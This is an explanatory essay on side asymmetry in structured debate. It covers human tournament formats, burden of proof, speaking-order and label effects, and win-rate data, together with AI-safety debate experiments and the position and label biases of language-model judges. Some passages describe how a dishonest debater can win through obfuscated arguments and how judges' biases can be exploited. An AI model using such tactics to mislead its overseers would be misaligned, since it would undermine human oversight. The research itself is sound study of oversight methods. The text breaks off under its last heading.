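# Side Asymmetry in Structured Debate: When the Proposition Loses and Whether Debaters Notice

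## Structured debate, its sides, and the ways they can be unequal

In a structured debate, two debaters or teams argue for and against a statement, called the motion, in a set order and within set length limits, and a judge then names the winner. The motion may recommend a policy ("This House would allow prisoners to vote") or claim that something is true ("This House believes that assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy"). The proposition defends the motion, and the opposition argues against it. American formats call these sides affirmative and negative, while British formats often call the proposition the Government. Tournament organisers usually assign the sides, sometimes only fifteen minutes before the first speech, so a debater may have to defend a motion she disagrees with.

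The judge decides who argued better, not whether the motion is true. Under the rulebook of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), the *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), judges imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who follows the news but has no specialist knowledge and no prior view on the topic. According to the manual, one side could become much harder to win from if judges went by their own opinions.

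Debate formats differ in which side speaks first and which speaks last. In Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format common in American high schools, the proposition opens with six minutes and the opposition replies with seven. The proposition then has four minutes, the opposition six, and the proposition closes with three. Each side gets a total of thirteen minutes, but the proposition has to answer a seven-minute speech in four minutes, and many debaters consider this four-minute speech the hardest of the round. In American college parliamentary debate, the proposition also speaks last, but only after the opposition gives two consecutive speeches totaling twelve minutes.

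British Parliamentary debate, the format used at the world championships, has eight speeches of seven minutes each. The sides alternate, with the proposition speaking first and the opposition last. The rules forbid the final speaker from introducing new arguments because nobody can reply to them. Debates usually have a single winner, but in this format two teams sit on each side and the judges rank all four from first to fourth.

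### Debate between AI systems

Researchers in AI safety took up debate because training a model normally requires someone who can tell its good answers from its bad ones, which gets difficult once the model knows more than its supervisor. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two models argue in front of a human judge who is weaker than either of them. Both models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and the models are trained to win it.

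The case for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters advising someone on where to go on vacation. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who wouldn't have thought of either point can still follow both. If the debaters are good, the line of argument they choose is also evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

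There is a formal version. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no" on a question *q*. Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob makes a reply *y*, and the judge's verdict is H(*q*, *x*, *y*), which equals 1 if Alice wins. With perfect play Alice wins exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when she has some statement that survives every possible reply. Bob needs only one reply that defeats whatever she said. Longer debates add further alternating quantifiers. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge meanwhile does only polynomial-time checking. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and leave it to experiment whether real judges and real models behave that way.

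Experiments on debate have given mixed results so far. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites one from 2022 in which debate did not make judges more accurate and one from 2023 in which it did. It also describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano raised in 2020. A debater with the wrong answer may build an argument so long and complicated that the honest opponent finds no short rebuttal, which makes the wrong answer easier to defend.

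### Motion debates and two-answer debates

The term "debate" covers two different designs. In a motion debate, one side affirms a statement and the other denies it. In a two-answer debate, each side defends a different answer, so there is a first answer and a second answer but no proposition.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the two-answer design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each comprehension question about a science-fiction story had two candidate answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Two language models that could read the story each defended one answer over three rounds, and a judge who could not read the story chose between the answers. The debaters received nearly identical instructions and wrote their speeches simultaneously in each round, so neither could see the other's speech for that round while writing its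 own.

Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal also has two answers, but the debaters choose what to argue and may choose the same answer. The researchers consider this an advantage over courtrooms and competitive debate because nobody has to lie. Khan and colleagues assigned the answers, so in every debate a model had to defend a false one.

The same question can often be debated either as a motion or as a choice between two answers. Irving and colleagues use the example "Should we interview Eve?" In a motion debate, the proposition argues for interviewing Eve, and the opposition can win by showing flaws in that case. If the second debater has to argue for interviewing Frank, showing flaws in the case for Eve may not be enough, because Frank might be worse. The choice of design therefore limits what an experiment can reveal. Two-answer debates can reveal that a judge favours whichever text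 comes first, but they cannot measure a handicap of the proposition, because they have no proposition.

### Five sources of inequality

A side's advantage is how far its win rate exceeds 50% when both sides' debaters are equally skilled. One way to get equal skill is self-debate, in which two copies of the same model argue against each other. If the opposition wins 60 of 100 such debates, its side advantage is 10 percentage points. An advantage like this has at least five possible causes, and the win rate alone is not enough to identify which one is responsible.

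One way the sides can be unequal is in their task, meaning what each must do to win. For example, on a motion to vaccinate law-abiding citizens first in a major epidemic, the proposition must show that these citizens should come first. The opposition must show that this policy is wrong, but under WUDC's rules it need not commit to another policy. The burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim or lose the debate. How heavy it is depends partly on convention. In Lincoln-Douglas debate, opinions differ over whether the opposition must show that the motion is false or only that the proposition has failed to support it. A judge who requires only the latter makes the opposition's job easier.

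A separate asymmetry is the speaking-order effect, a change in the chance of winning that comes from speaking earlier or later than the opponent. Perfect players are never worse off for hearing the other side first. In the formula above, Alice speaks first, so she needs a single statement that works against everything Bob might say. If Bob had to speak first, she would need only an answer to what he said.

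Irving and colleagues found the effect in a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the picture and took turns revealing one pixel at a time, four in all, to an image classifier that acted as judge. One program's goal was to get the judge to recognise the true digit, and the other's was to get it to guess wrong. The honest program won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. When the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance, those figures were 83.8% and 86.7%, so the size of an order effect can depend heavily on the other rules. The judge received only the positions and brightness of the revealed pixels, not who had revealed them or when, so the difference could not have come from how the game was presented to the judge.

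Written debates can have a reading-order effect, which is a change in the verdict caused by where a side's text appears in what the judge reads, regardless of who spoke first. In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, both models wrote at once, so neither spoke first, but one text still had to appear above the other on the page. Khan and colleagues found strong biases in their language-model judges, including position biases, so they had the judges evaluate every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time.

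A label effect is the effect of a side's name on the verdict. Suppose a judge reads a transcript and prefers "Debater A". If swapping the letters A and B throughout, with every argument left in place, makes the judge prefer the other text, the label caused the change. "Pro" and "Con" might have a larger effect than A and B because they have associations of their own.

The motion itself can also favour one side, since some motions are easier to attack than to defend and others are easier to defend. WUDC advises people who write motions to ask whether both sides can win equally often. It cautions that counting the arguments on each side won't settle this, because one argument may be far harder to answer than another. A motion may also be balanced among novices but lopsided among experts. The manual warns about motions that propose a drastic remedy when a milder one would clearly work better,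 because the opposition can propose the milder remedy and usually win. If the motion is rewritten so that the proposition defends the milder remedy, the advantage may switch sides even though the speaking order, the page and the labels stay the same. The side favoured by the motion can change from one motion to the next, whereas a heavier burden of proof would disadvantage the proposition across many motions.

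These sources are hard to separate in practice because ordinary formats combine them. Suppose that in 100 self-debates the proposition always speaks first, appears first in the transcript and is labelled "Pro", and that it loses 70 of them. Its task may have been harder, the opposition may have benefited from hearing the case before answering it, the judge may have favoured the text it read last or been biased against the label "Pro", or the motions may have been poor. Several of these causes may have acted together, and some may have offset others. For example, a preference for the first text might have partly compensated for a heavy burden on the proposition. Even a 50 to 50 result could come from two large effects that cancel out.

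Running a thousand more debates of the same kind would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal its cause. To find the cause, an experiment has to separate factors that have always occurred together, for instance by printing the opposition first in half the transcripts. Any count of wins alone leaves the cause similarly unclear, including the opposition's 43 wins out of 60 (71.7%) in a 2025 experiment with language models.

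In 2018, Irving and colleagues noted that turn-taking could give the first or the second player an advantage, and they listed three remedies. The debaters could speak simultaneously. They could hold two debates on each question, swapping places in between, and the judge could decide who did better overall. Or the judge could award points and add a fixed bonus for the disadvantaged player, as Go does for the player who moves second. All three remedies address speaking order, and none would help a proposition whose task is harder unless the debaters also swapped sides when they swapped places.

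### Unequal win rates and unfair judges

A side may also lose because its case is worse. Khan and colleagues had copies of the same model debate each other and measured a judge's accuracy as the share of debates in which the correct answer won. Language-model judges reached 76% and human judges 88%. In the terms used here, the correct answer had a side advantage of 26 points with the model judges and 38 points with the humans. Debate is supposed to produce this advantage, since an even split would mean the judges did no better than chance.

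Khan and colleagues call it an unfair advantage that some answers are easier to defend than others. They mean that it is unfair to the debaters; a judge who prefers the better-supported answer has done nothing wrong. A model that happened to receive the easier answers would look more persuasive than it is, so they had each pair of models swap answers and averaged the two win rates.

Reading-order and label effects are faults of the judge, because the verdict changes while the arguments stay word for word the same. A speaking-order effect is not necessarily the judge's fault. The second speaker may have given the better reply because of what she had heard, and any fault then lies in the format. When the sides have unequal tasks, the judge may simply be applying the burden-of-proof rule as written.

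A judge's prejudice about the subject is harder to detect. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) considers a judge with an ethical bias who gladly accepts any statement that reinforces it. Debaters who train to win in front of such a judge would learn to appeal to the bias, and the side it favours would keep winning. The judge's record alone would look the same as that of a good judge who keeps recognising the stronger case. Khan and colleagues could tell the two apart because their questions had known answers. A motion about whether assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy has no known answer, so a lopsided record on it could come from a biased judge, a weaker case or both.

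## Why the proposition may have the harder task

At the 2023 world championships, teams debated whether the Pacific Alliance, a trade bloc of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, should introduce a common currency. On a motion like this, the proposition has to show that separate currencies hold back trade between the four countries, that simpler measures won't fix the problem, that a shared currency is workable, that it would raise trade substantially, and that the gain is worth each country's loss of control over its own interest rates. If any one of these claims fails, the whole case seems to fail, so the opposition only has to refute one, and it can pick the weakest.

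If every claim in the proposition's case is essential, the opposition can concede all but one and still win by defeating that one. This is the main reason for thinking that the burden of proof handicaps the proposition even when both sides are equally skilled. The debate textbook *The Code of the Debater* covers separately how to attack the claims that a problem is serious, that it will persist without action, and that the plan would solve it. It also has a section on when to concede parts of the proposition's case for strategic reasons.

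The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a case has *n* links, and the proposition successfully defends each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole case survives is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. For five links at 0.9 each,

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The proposition wins 90% of the individual disputes but only 59% of the debates when its case has five links. Its chance of winning falls to 53% with six links, 48% with seven, and 35% with ten.

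The proposition with five links is still the favourite, though. For the debate to be even, its chance of defending each link would have to fall to about 87%. We can't work out that chance just by assuming equal skill. If equal skill meant a 50% chance on every link, the proposition would win only about 3% of debates, far fewer than it wins in human tournaments. So either links are usually much easier to defend than to refute, or real cases aren't much like chains.

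### How far a case resembles a chain

The links of a real case are rarely independent. In the currency debate, the same trade figures might support both the claim that separate currencies do harm and the claim that a shared one would help. A judge who trusts the figures will probably accept both claims, and one who doesn't will probably reject both. The proposition loses fewer debates when its failed links are concentrated in the same debates. Suppose a case has five links, and the proposition defends each with probability 0.98 in the half of debates where it has good evidence and 0.82 in the other half. The average is still 0.9, but the proposition now defends the whole case 64% of the time, compared with 59% if the probability were 0.9 in every debate.

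If a case needs all five of its links and each survives 90% of the time, the case survives between 50% and 90% of the time, whether or not the links fail independently. It survives 90% of the time if all the links fail in the same debates, and 50% if no two ever fail together. So in this example the chain can considerably reduce the proposition's chance of winning, but only more links or weaker ones could bring it below 50%.

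A proposition can also argue for its conclusion in more than one way. If it has two cases for the currency, each sufficient to win and each with a 59% chance of surviving, at least one survives 83% of the time, provided they fail independently. But speeches are short, and a second case takes time away from defending the first.

Judges don't always decide against the proposition when one link breaks, either. Charlotte Debate lists several standards debaters can ask a judge to apply, including "More True than False", under which the motion only has to hold more than half the time. If the opposition shows that the currency would raise trade by half as much as the proposition claimed, a judge who compares benefits with costs may still prefer the currency. The chain model fits all-or-nothing claims, such as whether the plan is possible, but it fits badly when a successful attack only makes a benefit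 smaller or less likely.

The opposition also takes risks when it attacks. If it argues that nobody would use the new currency and also that the new currency would wreck four economies, the two attacks undermine each other. An opposition that defends an alternative, such as lower customs fees, must likewise show that its remedy is workable and would do enough. If it offers no alternative, the judge may still wonder what happens to the problem if the proposition loses.

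Some motions name the alternative to what they propose. A motion that governments should prioritise renters over home owners, for example, leaves the opposition little choice but to defend the home owners. According to WUDC's *Motion Statistics* (2023), the proposition did better than the opposition on three of the nine motions in the preliminary rounds. One was the motion on renters, and another compared viewing the quality of art as subjective with viewing it as objective. These results would be expected if having something to defend reduces the opposition's advantage. But the opposition did better on a motion about data journalism displacing qualitative journalism, which also named both alternatives.

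### Presumption, the status quo and wording

Presumption is the rule for who wins when neither side has proved anything. In a criminal trial it protects the defendant, and debaters usually give it to the opposition. The burden of proof determines how much the proposition must show, while presumption applies only if the judge finds the debate level at the end.

Presumption matters only when judges find a debate level, so its effect depends on how often that happens. Suppose judges find 10% of debates level, give all of these to the opposition, and split the rest evenly. The opposition then wins 55%. Under the same assumptions, presumption alone could explain the opposition's 71.7% win rate in the 2025 experiment with language models only if 43% of the debates were level, but judges who have heard half an hour or more of argument can usually find some reason to prefer one side. Many debaters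 also hold that presumption favors whichever side proposes the smaller change, so an opposition with an ambitious alternative could lose it.

Judges may feel a psychological pull toward the status quo even when they apply no rule that favors it. The status quo is familiar and its faults are known, whereas a new policy could go wrong in ways that nobody in the room has thought of. If this makes judges cautious, the proposition will do worse whenever it recommends a change, even if it proves every link it was asked to prove.

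A pull towards the status quo can explain only part of a general disadvantage, because many motions don't recommend a change. "NATO has done more harm than good", for example, is a claim about the past. Other motions propose changing something widely disliked, which the opposition then has to defend. Californian school tournaments held between 2020 and 2023, some of them online, allow a rough comparison because organisers set a new motion for almost every round. The proposition won 320 of 665 debates (48%) on motions that recommended an action, and 95 of 183 (52%) on motions that made a claim of fact or value. A pull towards the status quo would produce a difference in this direction, but a gap of four percentage points could easily arise by chance in samples of this size.

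A motion's wording decides which side has the harder task. A motion that begins "That we oppose..." makes the proposition the attacker. If attacking were reliably easier, propositions should do well on such motions. EduDrift's *Motion Statistics*, from the 2025 Australasian championship, shows that the proposition won one of seven debates on opposing court-mandated behaviour programmes for men, and six of nine on opposing bans on sex-selective abortion. BJISDC's *Motion Statistics* (2025), from a schools tournament, records nine proposition wins to seven on opposing the industrialisation of science. Across the three motions, each side won sixteen debates. That is far too few to settle the matter, but it doesn't suggest that attackers win whichever side they are on.

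Teams at the Australasian championships can veto motions before a debate, and their vetoes show which motions they expect to be hard. Propositions cast fifteen of the seventeen vetoes against the motion on behaviour programmes, and they lost six of the seven debates on it. Oppositions cast all sixteen vetoes against a motion that single-sex schools are in girls' interests, and propositions won seven of the nine debates. Vetoes don't always predict the results, however. Krabi Australs' *Motion Statistics* (2023) show sixteen proposition vetoes and one opposition veto against a motion that Apple should make its products easier to repair, but each side won six debates. The results are also subject to a selection effect, since the teams with the least idea of how to defend the motion may have vetoed it and never argued it.

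Wording can make a motion too hard for either the proposition or the opposition, so its effects would tend to cancel out over many motions. It puts the proposition at a general disadvantage only if motion writers repeatedly make the same mistake, such as proposing drastic remedies. Researchers who examined 540 debates on 24 motions at Japanese high-school tournaments did find four traits that partly explained why some motions were hard for the proposition.

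A lopsided motion may also reflect the judges' politics. *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a thesis from Texas Tech University, found signs of political bias in American parliamentary debate, both in tournament results and in surveys of how people perceived the judging. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) used a statistical model of 118 public debates to try to separate the strength of debaters' arguments from their style. But that separation doesn't show whether an argument persuades people because it is good or because they already agreed with it.

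### What the proposition gets in return

The proposition has several advantages that the chain argument leaves out. First, it usually defines the motion. In the currency debate, it might define a common currency as one that companies use for cross-border trade while each country keeps its own money. That would remove most of the harm from giving up control over interest rates, so the proposition would no longer need the link that was probably hardest to defend.

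The proposition's freedom to define the motion is limited. Guidance from the World Schools Debating Championships, an international competition for national school teams, requires a definition that "the ordinary intelligent person would accept", and the opposition can complain that a definition leaves nothing to dispute. Within those limits, the proposition chooses which claims it will have to prove, and a sensible proposition chooses ones it can defend. This may partly explain why individual links survive more than half the time.

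Speaking first also lets the proposition frame the dispute. If it presents the currency as a question of trade, an opposition that cares mainly about national independence has to spend time explaining why independence matters more. The value of framing depends on how early the judge forms an opinion and how readily the judge changes it.

In formats with a long-running topic, such as American college policy debate, the proposition can prepare its case months in advance, while the opposition has to prepare for many possible cases. Yet in the 2024 final of the national college policy championship, Michigan won the coin toss and chose to oppose, according to the National Debate Tournament's *NDT alumni news for 2024* (2024). Kansas then defended a plan of its own choosing, a promise by the United States not to use nuclear weapons first. Michigan may have had a good answer to that plan or a general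 preference for opposing, and we can't tell which from one choice. When the motion is announced fifteen minutes before the debate, neither team has this head start.

The proposition also has the last word in some formats. Under the rules of the World Schools Debating Championships (2007), each side gives a short reply speech after the main speeches, the opposition first and the proposition second. Lincoln-Douglas debate also ends with the proposition. British Parliamentary debate ends with the opposition whip, who, according to Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, summarises the whole debate from the opposition's point of view. Win rates by side in any of these formats therefore combine the effects of each side's task and speaking order.

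### Win rates in human debates

A general disadvantage would show up across formats and motions, so an overall win rate is not enough to establish one. Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer assembled a dataset of college Lincoln-Douglas rounds from twelve years to test for both an overall bias and biases on particular topics, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, where they work. In *LD Debate Side Bias Analysis*, the programmer inventshah published software that collects high-school Lincoln-Douglas results from Tabroom, a website where tournaments post them, and runs statistical tests on them. A single judge sees too few debates to provide much evidence. One judge whose public record is mostly of high-school Lincoln-Douglas voted for the opposition 73 times and the proposition 62 times, a 54% share for the opposition that could easily be chance.

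The preliminary rounds of the 2023 world championships comprised 576 debates, 64 on each of nine motions. The four teams in a debate receive three, two, one and zero points, so a team's score is the number of teams it beat, and the average is 1.5. Over the nine rounds, opposition teams averaged 1.60 points and proposition teams 1.40. Excluding points for beating the other team on the same side, an opposition team finished above a proposition team in about 55% of comparisons. If the teams on the two sides were equally good on average, this is a side advantage of 5 percentage points.

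The table compares this with results from smaller tournaments. ABP's *Motion Statistics* (2020) and VBC's *Motion Statistics* (2026) come from British Parliamentary tournaments, and Australs' *Motion Statistics* (2018) comes from the Australasian championship. SSDI's *Motion Statistics*, like BJISDC's, comes from a schools tournament with one team on each side. For British Parliamentary debates, the last column gives the share of comparisons in which an opposition team finished above a proposition team. For the others, it gives the share of debates the opposition won.

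| Tournament | Results counted | Opposition's share |
|---|---|---|
| WUDC, 2023 | 576 debates, nine motions | 55% |
| ABP, 2020 | first two rounds, 40 debates in the first | 55% |
| VBC, 2026 | first two rounds, 19 debates in the first | 42% |
| Australs, 2018 | first round, 45 debates, three motions | 62% |
| SSDI, 2025 | first three rounds, 87 debates | 55% |
| BJISDC, 2025 | four rounds, 64 debates | 52% |
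| Californian school tournaments, 2020–2023 | 848 debates, 70 motions | 51% |

The opposition is ahead in six of the seven rows, but usually by little, and the smaller samples have wide margins of error. The largest sample, 848 debates from California, is nearly even, which makes a general proposition disadvantage of more than about 4 points unlikely at such tournaments. At three other Californian tournaments, where the records count judges' votes instead of debates, the proposition received 378 of 684 votes, or 55%. These results suggest a modest opposition advantage in some competitions, but not a general one.

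Differences between motions are larger than the overall lead. At the 2023 world championships, opposition teams finished above proposition teams in 71% of comparisons on whether Taiwan should pursue friendlier ties with China, but in only 44% on whether to regard the quality of art as subjective. The results for the nine motions varied by about 9 percentage points around their average, compared with the 4 or so expected from chance if every motion had been equally hard. Because of this variation, the average is less certain than 576 debates might suggest. If the nine motions are treated as a sample of all those organisers might set, the results are compatible with anything from a proposition advantage of 2 points to an opposition advantage of 12.

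Side and speaking order are especially hard to separate in British Parliamentary debate, where the opposition speaks last and, if the chain argument is right, also has the easier task. The four teams' scores hint at which matters more. In 2023 the first opposition team averaged 1.75 points and the first proposition team 1.48. The second opposition team, which speaks last, averaged 1.45, and the second proposition team 1.32. If speaking last were the main cause, one would expect a bigger gap between the second teams than between the first, but it was about half as large.

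At an invitational tournament in 2014, by contrast, the second opposition team tended to do best and the first proposition team worst. The organisers recruited forty people with no experience of competitive debating to judge the twenty preliminary debates in panels alongside experienced judges. The newcomers favoured the same positions more strongly than the experienced judges did, so the opposition's advantage at that tournament probably did not come only from habits that judges pick up on the debating circuit. It could still have come from the opposition having an easier task, from the opposition speaking last, or from the motions, and twenty debates is a small sample.

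### Debates decided by a change in the audience's vote

Intelligence Squared US, a series of public debates now called Open to Debate, uses a different rule. The audience votes for, against or undecided before the debate and again afterwards, and the side whose share rises by more percentage points wins. Nobody has to decide whether the proposition has met its burden of proof, and a listener who rejects one of its claims may still come to support the motion, so the chain argument is weaker here.

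Awarding victory to the side that gains more support puts the more popular side at a disadvantage, because it has fewer people left to win over. In a 2014 debate on legalising assisted suicide, 63% of the audience supported the motion at the start, 11% opposed it and 26% were undecided. Support rose by 4 percentage points and opposition by 11, so the opposition won even though 67% of the audience now supported the motion.

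O'Connell, in *Winning a Debate*, analysed 88 of these debates and found seven in which the proposition began with at least 60% of the vote. The opposition won six of them. The pattern did not appear when the opposition was the popular side, and O'Connell warns that the sample is very small. Under a simple vote at the end, by contrast, the side that was more popular at the start usually won. The same motion and speeches could therefore favour the proposition under one rule and the opposition under the other.

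These audiences don't appear very reluctant to vote for change. Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, looked at 119 debates and found that unpopular positions tended to gain support and popular ones to lose it, except on economic and political topics. Proposals to ration end-of-life care and to ban college football produced swings of 38 and 37 points towards the proposition. An updated list from Open to Debate also includes a 36-point swing the other way, against ending corporate subsidies. The rule rewards a side for starting with few supporters, so the swings for the proposition don't prove that judges welcome change.

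O'Connell also tried an alternative measure, under which a side wins only if it converts a larger share of both the undecided voters and the other side's supporters. This reversed the official result in six of the 88 debates, five of them from an opposition win to a proposition win. In one of those five, on whether safe spaces are dangerous, 57% of the audience began in favour. The proposition converted 44% of its opponents and lost 26% of its own supporters, but it had started with so many more supporters that it finished one point down and officially lost.

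## Speaking order, reading order and labels

The first speaker has the advantage of framing the dispute, while the second can answer what the first has said and may also have the last word.

When debaters take turns, the second speaker can reply to one more speech than the first. If each gives three speeches, the second debater hears all three of her opponent's before giving her last, so she can answer all of them. The first debater can answer only two of hers, because he gives his last speech before she gives her third. If both write at the same time in each round, each can answer two. In the 2025 experiment where the opposition won 43 of 60 debates, the debaters wrote simultaneously, so an extra reply can't explain that result.

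The second debater's extra reply should matter less in a long debate, because with ten speeches each, only a tenth of what she says goes unanswered. It should matter more if she can save her best argument for the end, which British Parliamentary rules forbid.

Psychologists call the advantage of early material a primacy effect and the advantage of late material a recency effect. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell produced both in a 1959 experiment with the transcript of a civil trial, divided into one block for the plaintiff and one for the defence. When people took in the blocks back to back and gave their opinion a week later, the first side had the advantage. When a week separated the blocks and people gave their opinion straight after the second, the later side did better. A debate judge usually hears both sides in one sitting and decides at once. Miller and Campbell found no clear advantage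 for either side under those conditions, so their experiment gives little reason to expect a large effect in debates.

### Three effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick the winners of written debates from debate.org, a website where users debated each other and other users voted. Newer models have since replaced both, but the study is still useful because it varied the labels, the order of the answer options and the closing speaker separately.

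On the website, the side that spoke last won 67.5% of 6,058 debates. Con often closed, and it won between 55% and 63% of debates, depending on the number of rounds. These figures don't prove that speaking last helps. A user who started a debate usually spoke first and waited for somebody to accept the challenge, so the second speaker could look at the motion and the opponent and pick debates she expected to win.

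The researchers therefore built a balanced set of 1,300 debates. Pro opened half of them and Con the other half, and each side won half of those it opened, so a judge who agreed with the voters would choose Pro half the time and the closing side half the time. They then varied the two sides' names and the order in which the prompt listed them as possible answers.

GPT-3.5 chose Con more often when the prompt listed Con second, whatever the sides were called. GPT-4 also leaned towards the second option. The order of the speeches stayed the same, so this effect came entirely from how the researchers asked the question.

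GPT-3.5's verdicts were also biased toward some labels. They favored "B" over "A" and "-1" over "1", but showed no significant bias between "P" and "C". The table's percentages come from the study's counts of GPT-3.5's verdicts when the prompt always listed Pro as the first option.

| Labels for Pro and Con | Pro's share when Pro spoke last | Con's share when Con spoke last | Con's share of all verdicts |
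|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 61% | 67% | 53% |
| P and C | 62% | 71% | 54% |
| 1 and -1 | 37% | 89% | 76% |
| Pro and Con | 65% | 63% | 50% |

Renaming the sides from A and B to 1 and -1 raised Con's share of the verdicts by 23 percentage points, although the arguments stayed the same. It also cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 82% to 72% on a larger set of debates that kept the website's own proportions of Pro and Con wins. GPT-4, by contrast, was most accurate with 1 and -1 (86%) and least accurate with Pro and Con (80%), so labels that work well for one model may work badly for another.

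GPT-3.5 also favoured the side that closed the debate. With every set of labels, the last speaker won between 63% and 67% of the verdicts, averaged over debates that Pro closed and debates that Con closed. With the labels 1 and -1, the preference for "-1" was strong enough to hide this advantage when Pro closed.

The 13 to 17 points above an even split may overstate the bias, because the researchers balanced the debates by votes and not by quality. If last speakers on debate.org argued better on average, some of them will have lost the vote despite making the better case. A good judge would then prefer the last speaker in more than half of the balanced debates.

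After Liu and colleagues shuffled both the labels and the order of the options, GPT-3.5 still leaned towards Pro, while GPT-4 did so less obviously. They suggest that GPT-3.5 may tend to agree with whatever statement is being debated. A preference for Pro helps the proposition, so under such a judge the two sides could win equally often even if the proposition carried a heavy burden of proof.

Khan and colleagues found a similar problem in their two-answer debates, where some language-model judges kept choosing A after the researchers swapped the arguments. A judge that answers "A" both times is right once and wrong once, so its average accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. But if the argument at the top of the page is always labelled A, swapping the arguments doesn't show whether the judge prefers the label or the position.

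### Taking turns or writing at once

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran both sequential and simultaneous debates on 145 questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a struggling student who needs to pass the exam. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each gave three speeches of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

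In the sequential debates, every pair of models met 290 times, and each model opened half of these debates. The second debater won significantly more than half in five of the six pairings. Significance at the usual 5% level requires about 163 wins out of 290, or 56%, so the second debater won at least that share in each of the five.

The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most one-sided pairing, where o3 won 76% of the debates. Perhaps too few of these debates were close enough for the order to decide them.

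Carro and colleagues attribute the second debater's advantage to the extra reply and the last word, which always came together. But the debaters also differed in that the first chose which position to defend and the second had to take the other. Before choosing, the first debater read a description of a judge whose character clashed with the model's own views. The models often chose the position that such a judge would like.

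The real judge had no such character and had instructions to be objective. To suit that character, first debaters often argued against their own views, which left the second debater with the position the first believed in. Carro and colleagues also found that models argue more persuasively for positions they agree with. The judge tended to choose the same position on a question no matter which debater defended it, with an average agreement of 86% across the sequential debates. Some of the second debater's advantage may therefore have come from having the better position. Having each model open half the debates doesn't solve this, because the model that opened also chose which position to defend.

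In the simultaneous debates, the researchers assigned the positions, had every model argue both, and showed the judge the arguments in both orders. They give no matching figure for the second debater in this format, so the two formats can be compared only by how well each model did. The models ranked similarly in both. On the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into chances of winning, o3 scored 108 in sequential debates and 111 in simultaneous ones.

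The two weakest models swapped ranks, though. Gemini 2.0 Flash finished slightly ahead of GPT-4o when the models took turns and well behind it when they wrote simultaneously. Gemini's rating was about 35 points lower in the simultaneous debates, which is equivalent to a drop of roughly 5 percentage points in its expected win rate against an equal opponent. A format can therefore favour one model over another even when each opens equally often.

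*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by many of the same researchers. They used only simultaneous debates, citing the 2025 result as their reason for avoiding the sequential format.

### Human judges and detective stories

People who judged written debates about detective stories favoured the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) recruited 369 people, who each read one debate between two language models. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story and had to decide which suspect was guilty.

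Each side gave three speeches, first presenting facts from the story, then making its accusation, and finally rebutting the other side. The experiment mainly tested whether rhetorical tricks, such as needless jargon or logical fallacies, would win votes for the side that used them. They did, by 8.6 percentage points on average.

Speaking order made a bigger difference. Judges chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the other 59% of those second cases, they chose the innocent suspect, whose accuser had spoken first. Judges therefore sided with the first speaker more often than not, whether or not that speaker was right.

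The gap was wider in the debates without any tricks, which 72 people judged. Judges were right 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% of the time when it spoke second, with the other 68% choosing the first speaker. Overall, 51 of the 72 (71%) sided with the first speaker. Across all 369 judges, 61% sided with the first speaker, while only about 51% identified the culprit. When the second speaker used one of the tricks, the share siding with the first speaker fell to 50%.

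The experiment never changed the order of the two sides within a story, which is a serious weakness. In two of the only four stories, about a missing quarterback and a stolen necklace, the side accusing the culprit always spoke first. In the other two, about a missing briefcase and a school trophy, it always spoke second. The 63% and 41% figures therefore come from different pairs of stories. If the culprit was easier to identify in the first pair, the same figures could have appeared without any order effect.

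Liu and colleagues describe the speaking order as balanced, and the culprit's accuser did open in half the stories. But recruiting more judges could not have separated the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. There are six ways to choose two stories out of four, so a random draw would make the accuser open in the two easiest stories one time in six. The reported significance level, below 0.001, doesn't allow for this because it was calculated as if the 369 verdicts were independent.

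Language models' verdicts on the same four debates count somewhat against this explanation. Before recruiting people, the researchers showed the debates to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the versions without tricks, the models chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. If the evidence in the stories had simply favoured the first speaker, the models would probably have leaned that way too. But 24 verdicts on four texts are very few, and models may find different evidence convincing than people do.

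Even if the effect is real, speaking order may not be the cause. The first speaker was also at the top of the page and always had the label "Side A". Going second brought little benefit, because the models never answered each other's words. The researchers had planned the content of every speech in advance, and each debater replied to a fixed summary of the opposing claim. The result may show how people read a page with two accounts on it, and it gives little information about debates in which the second speaker can react.

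### Reading order in newer model judges

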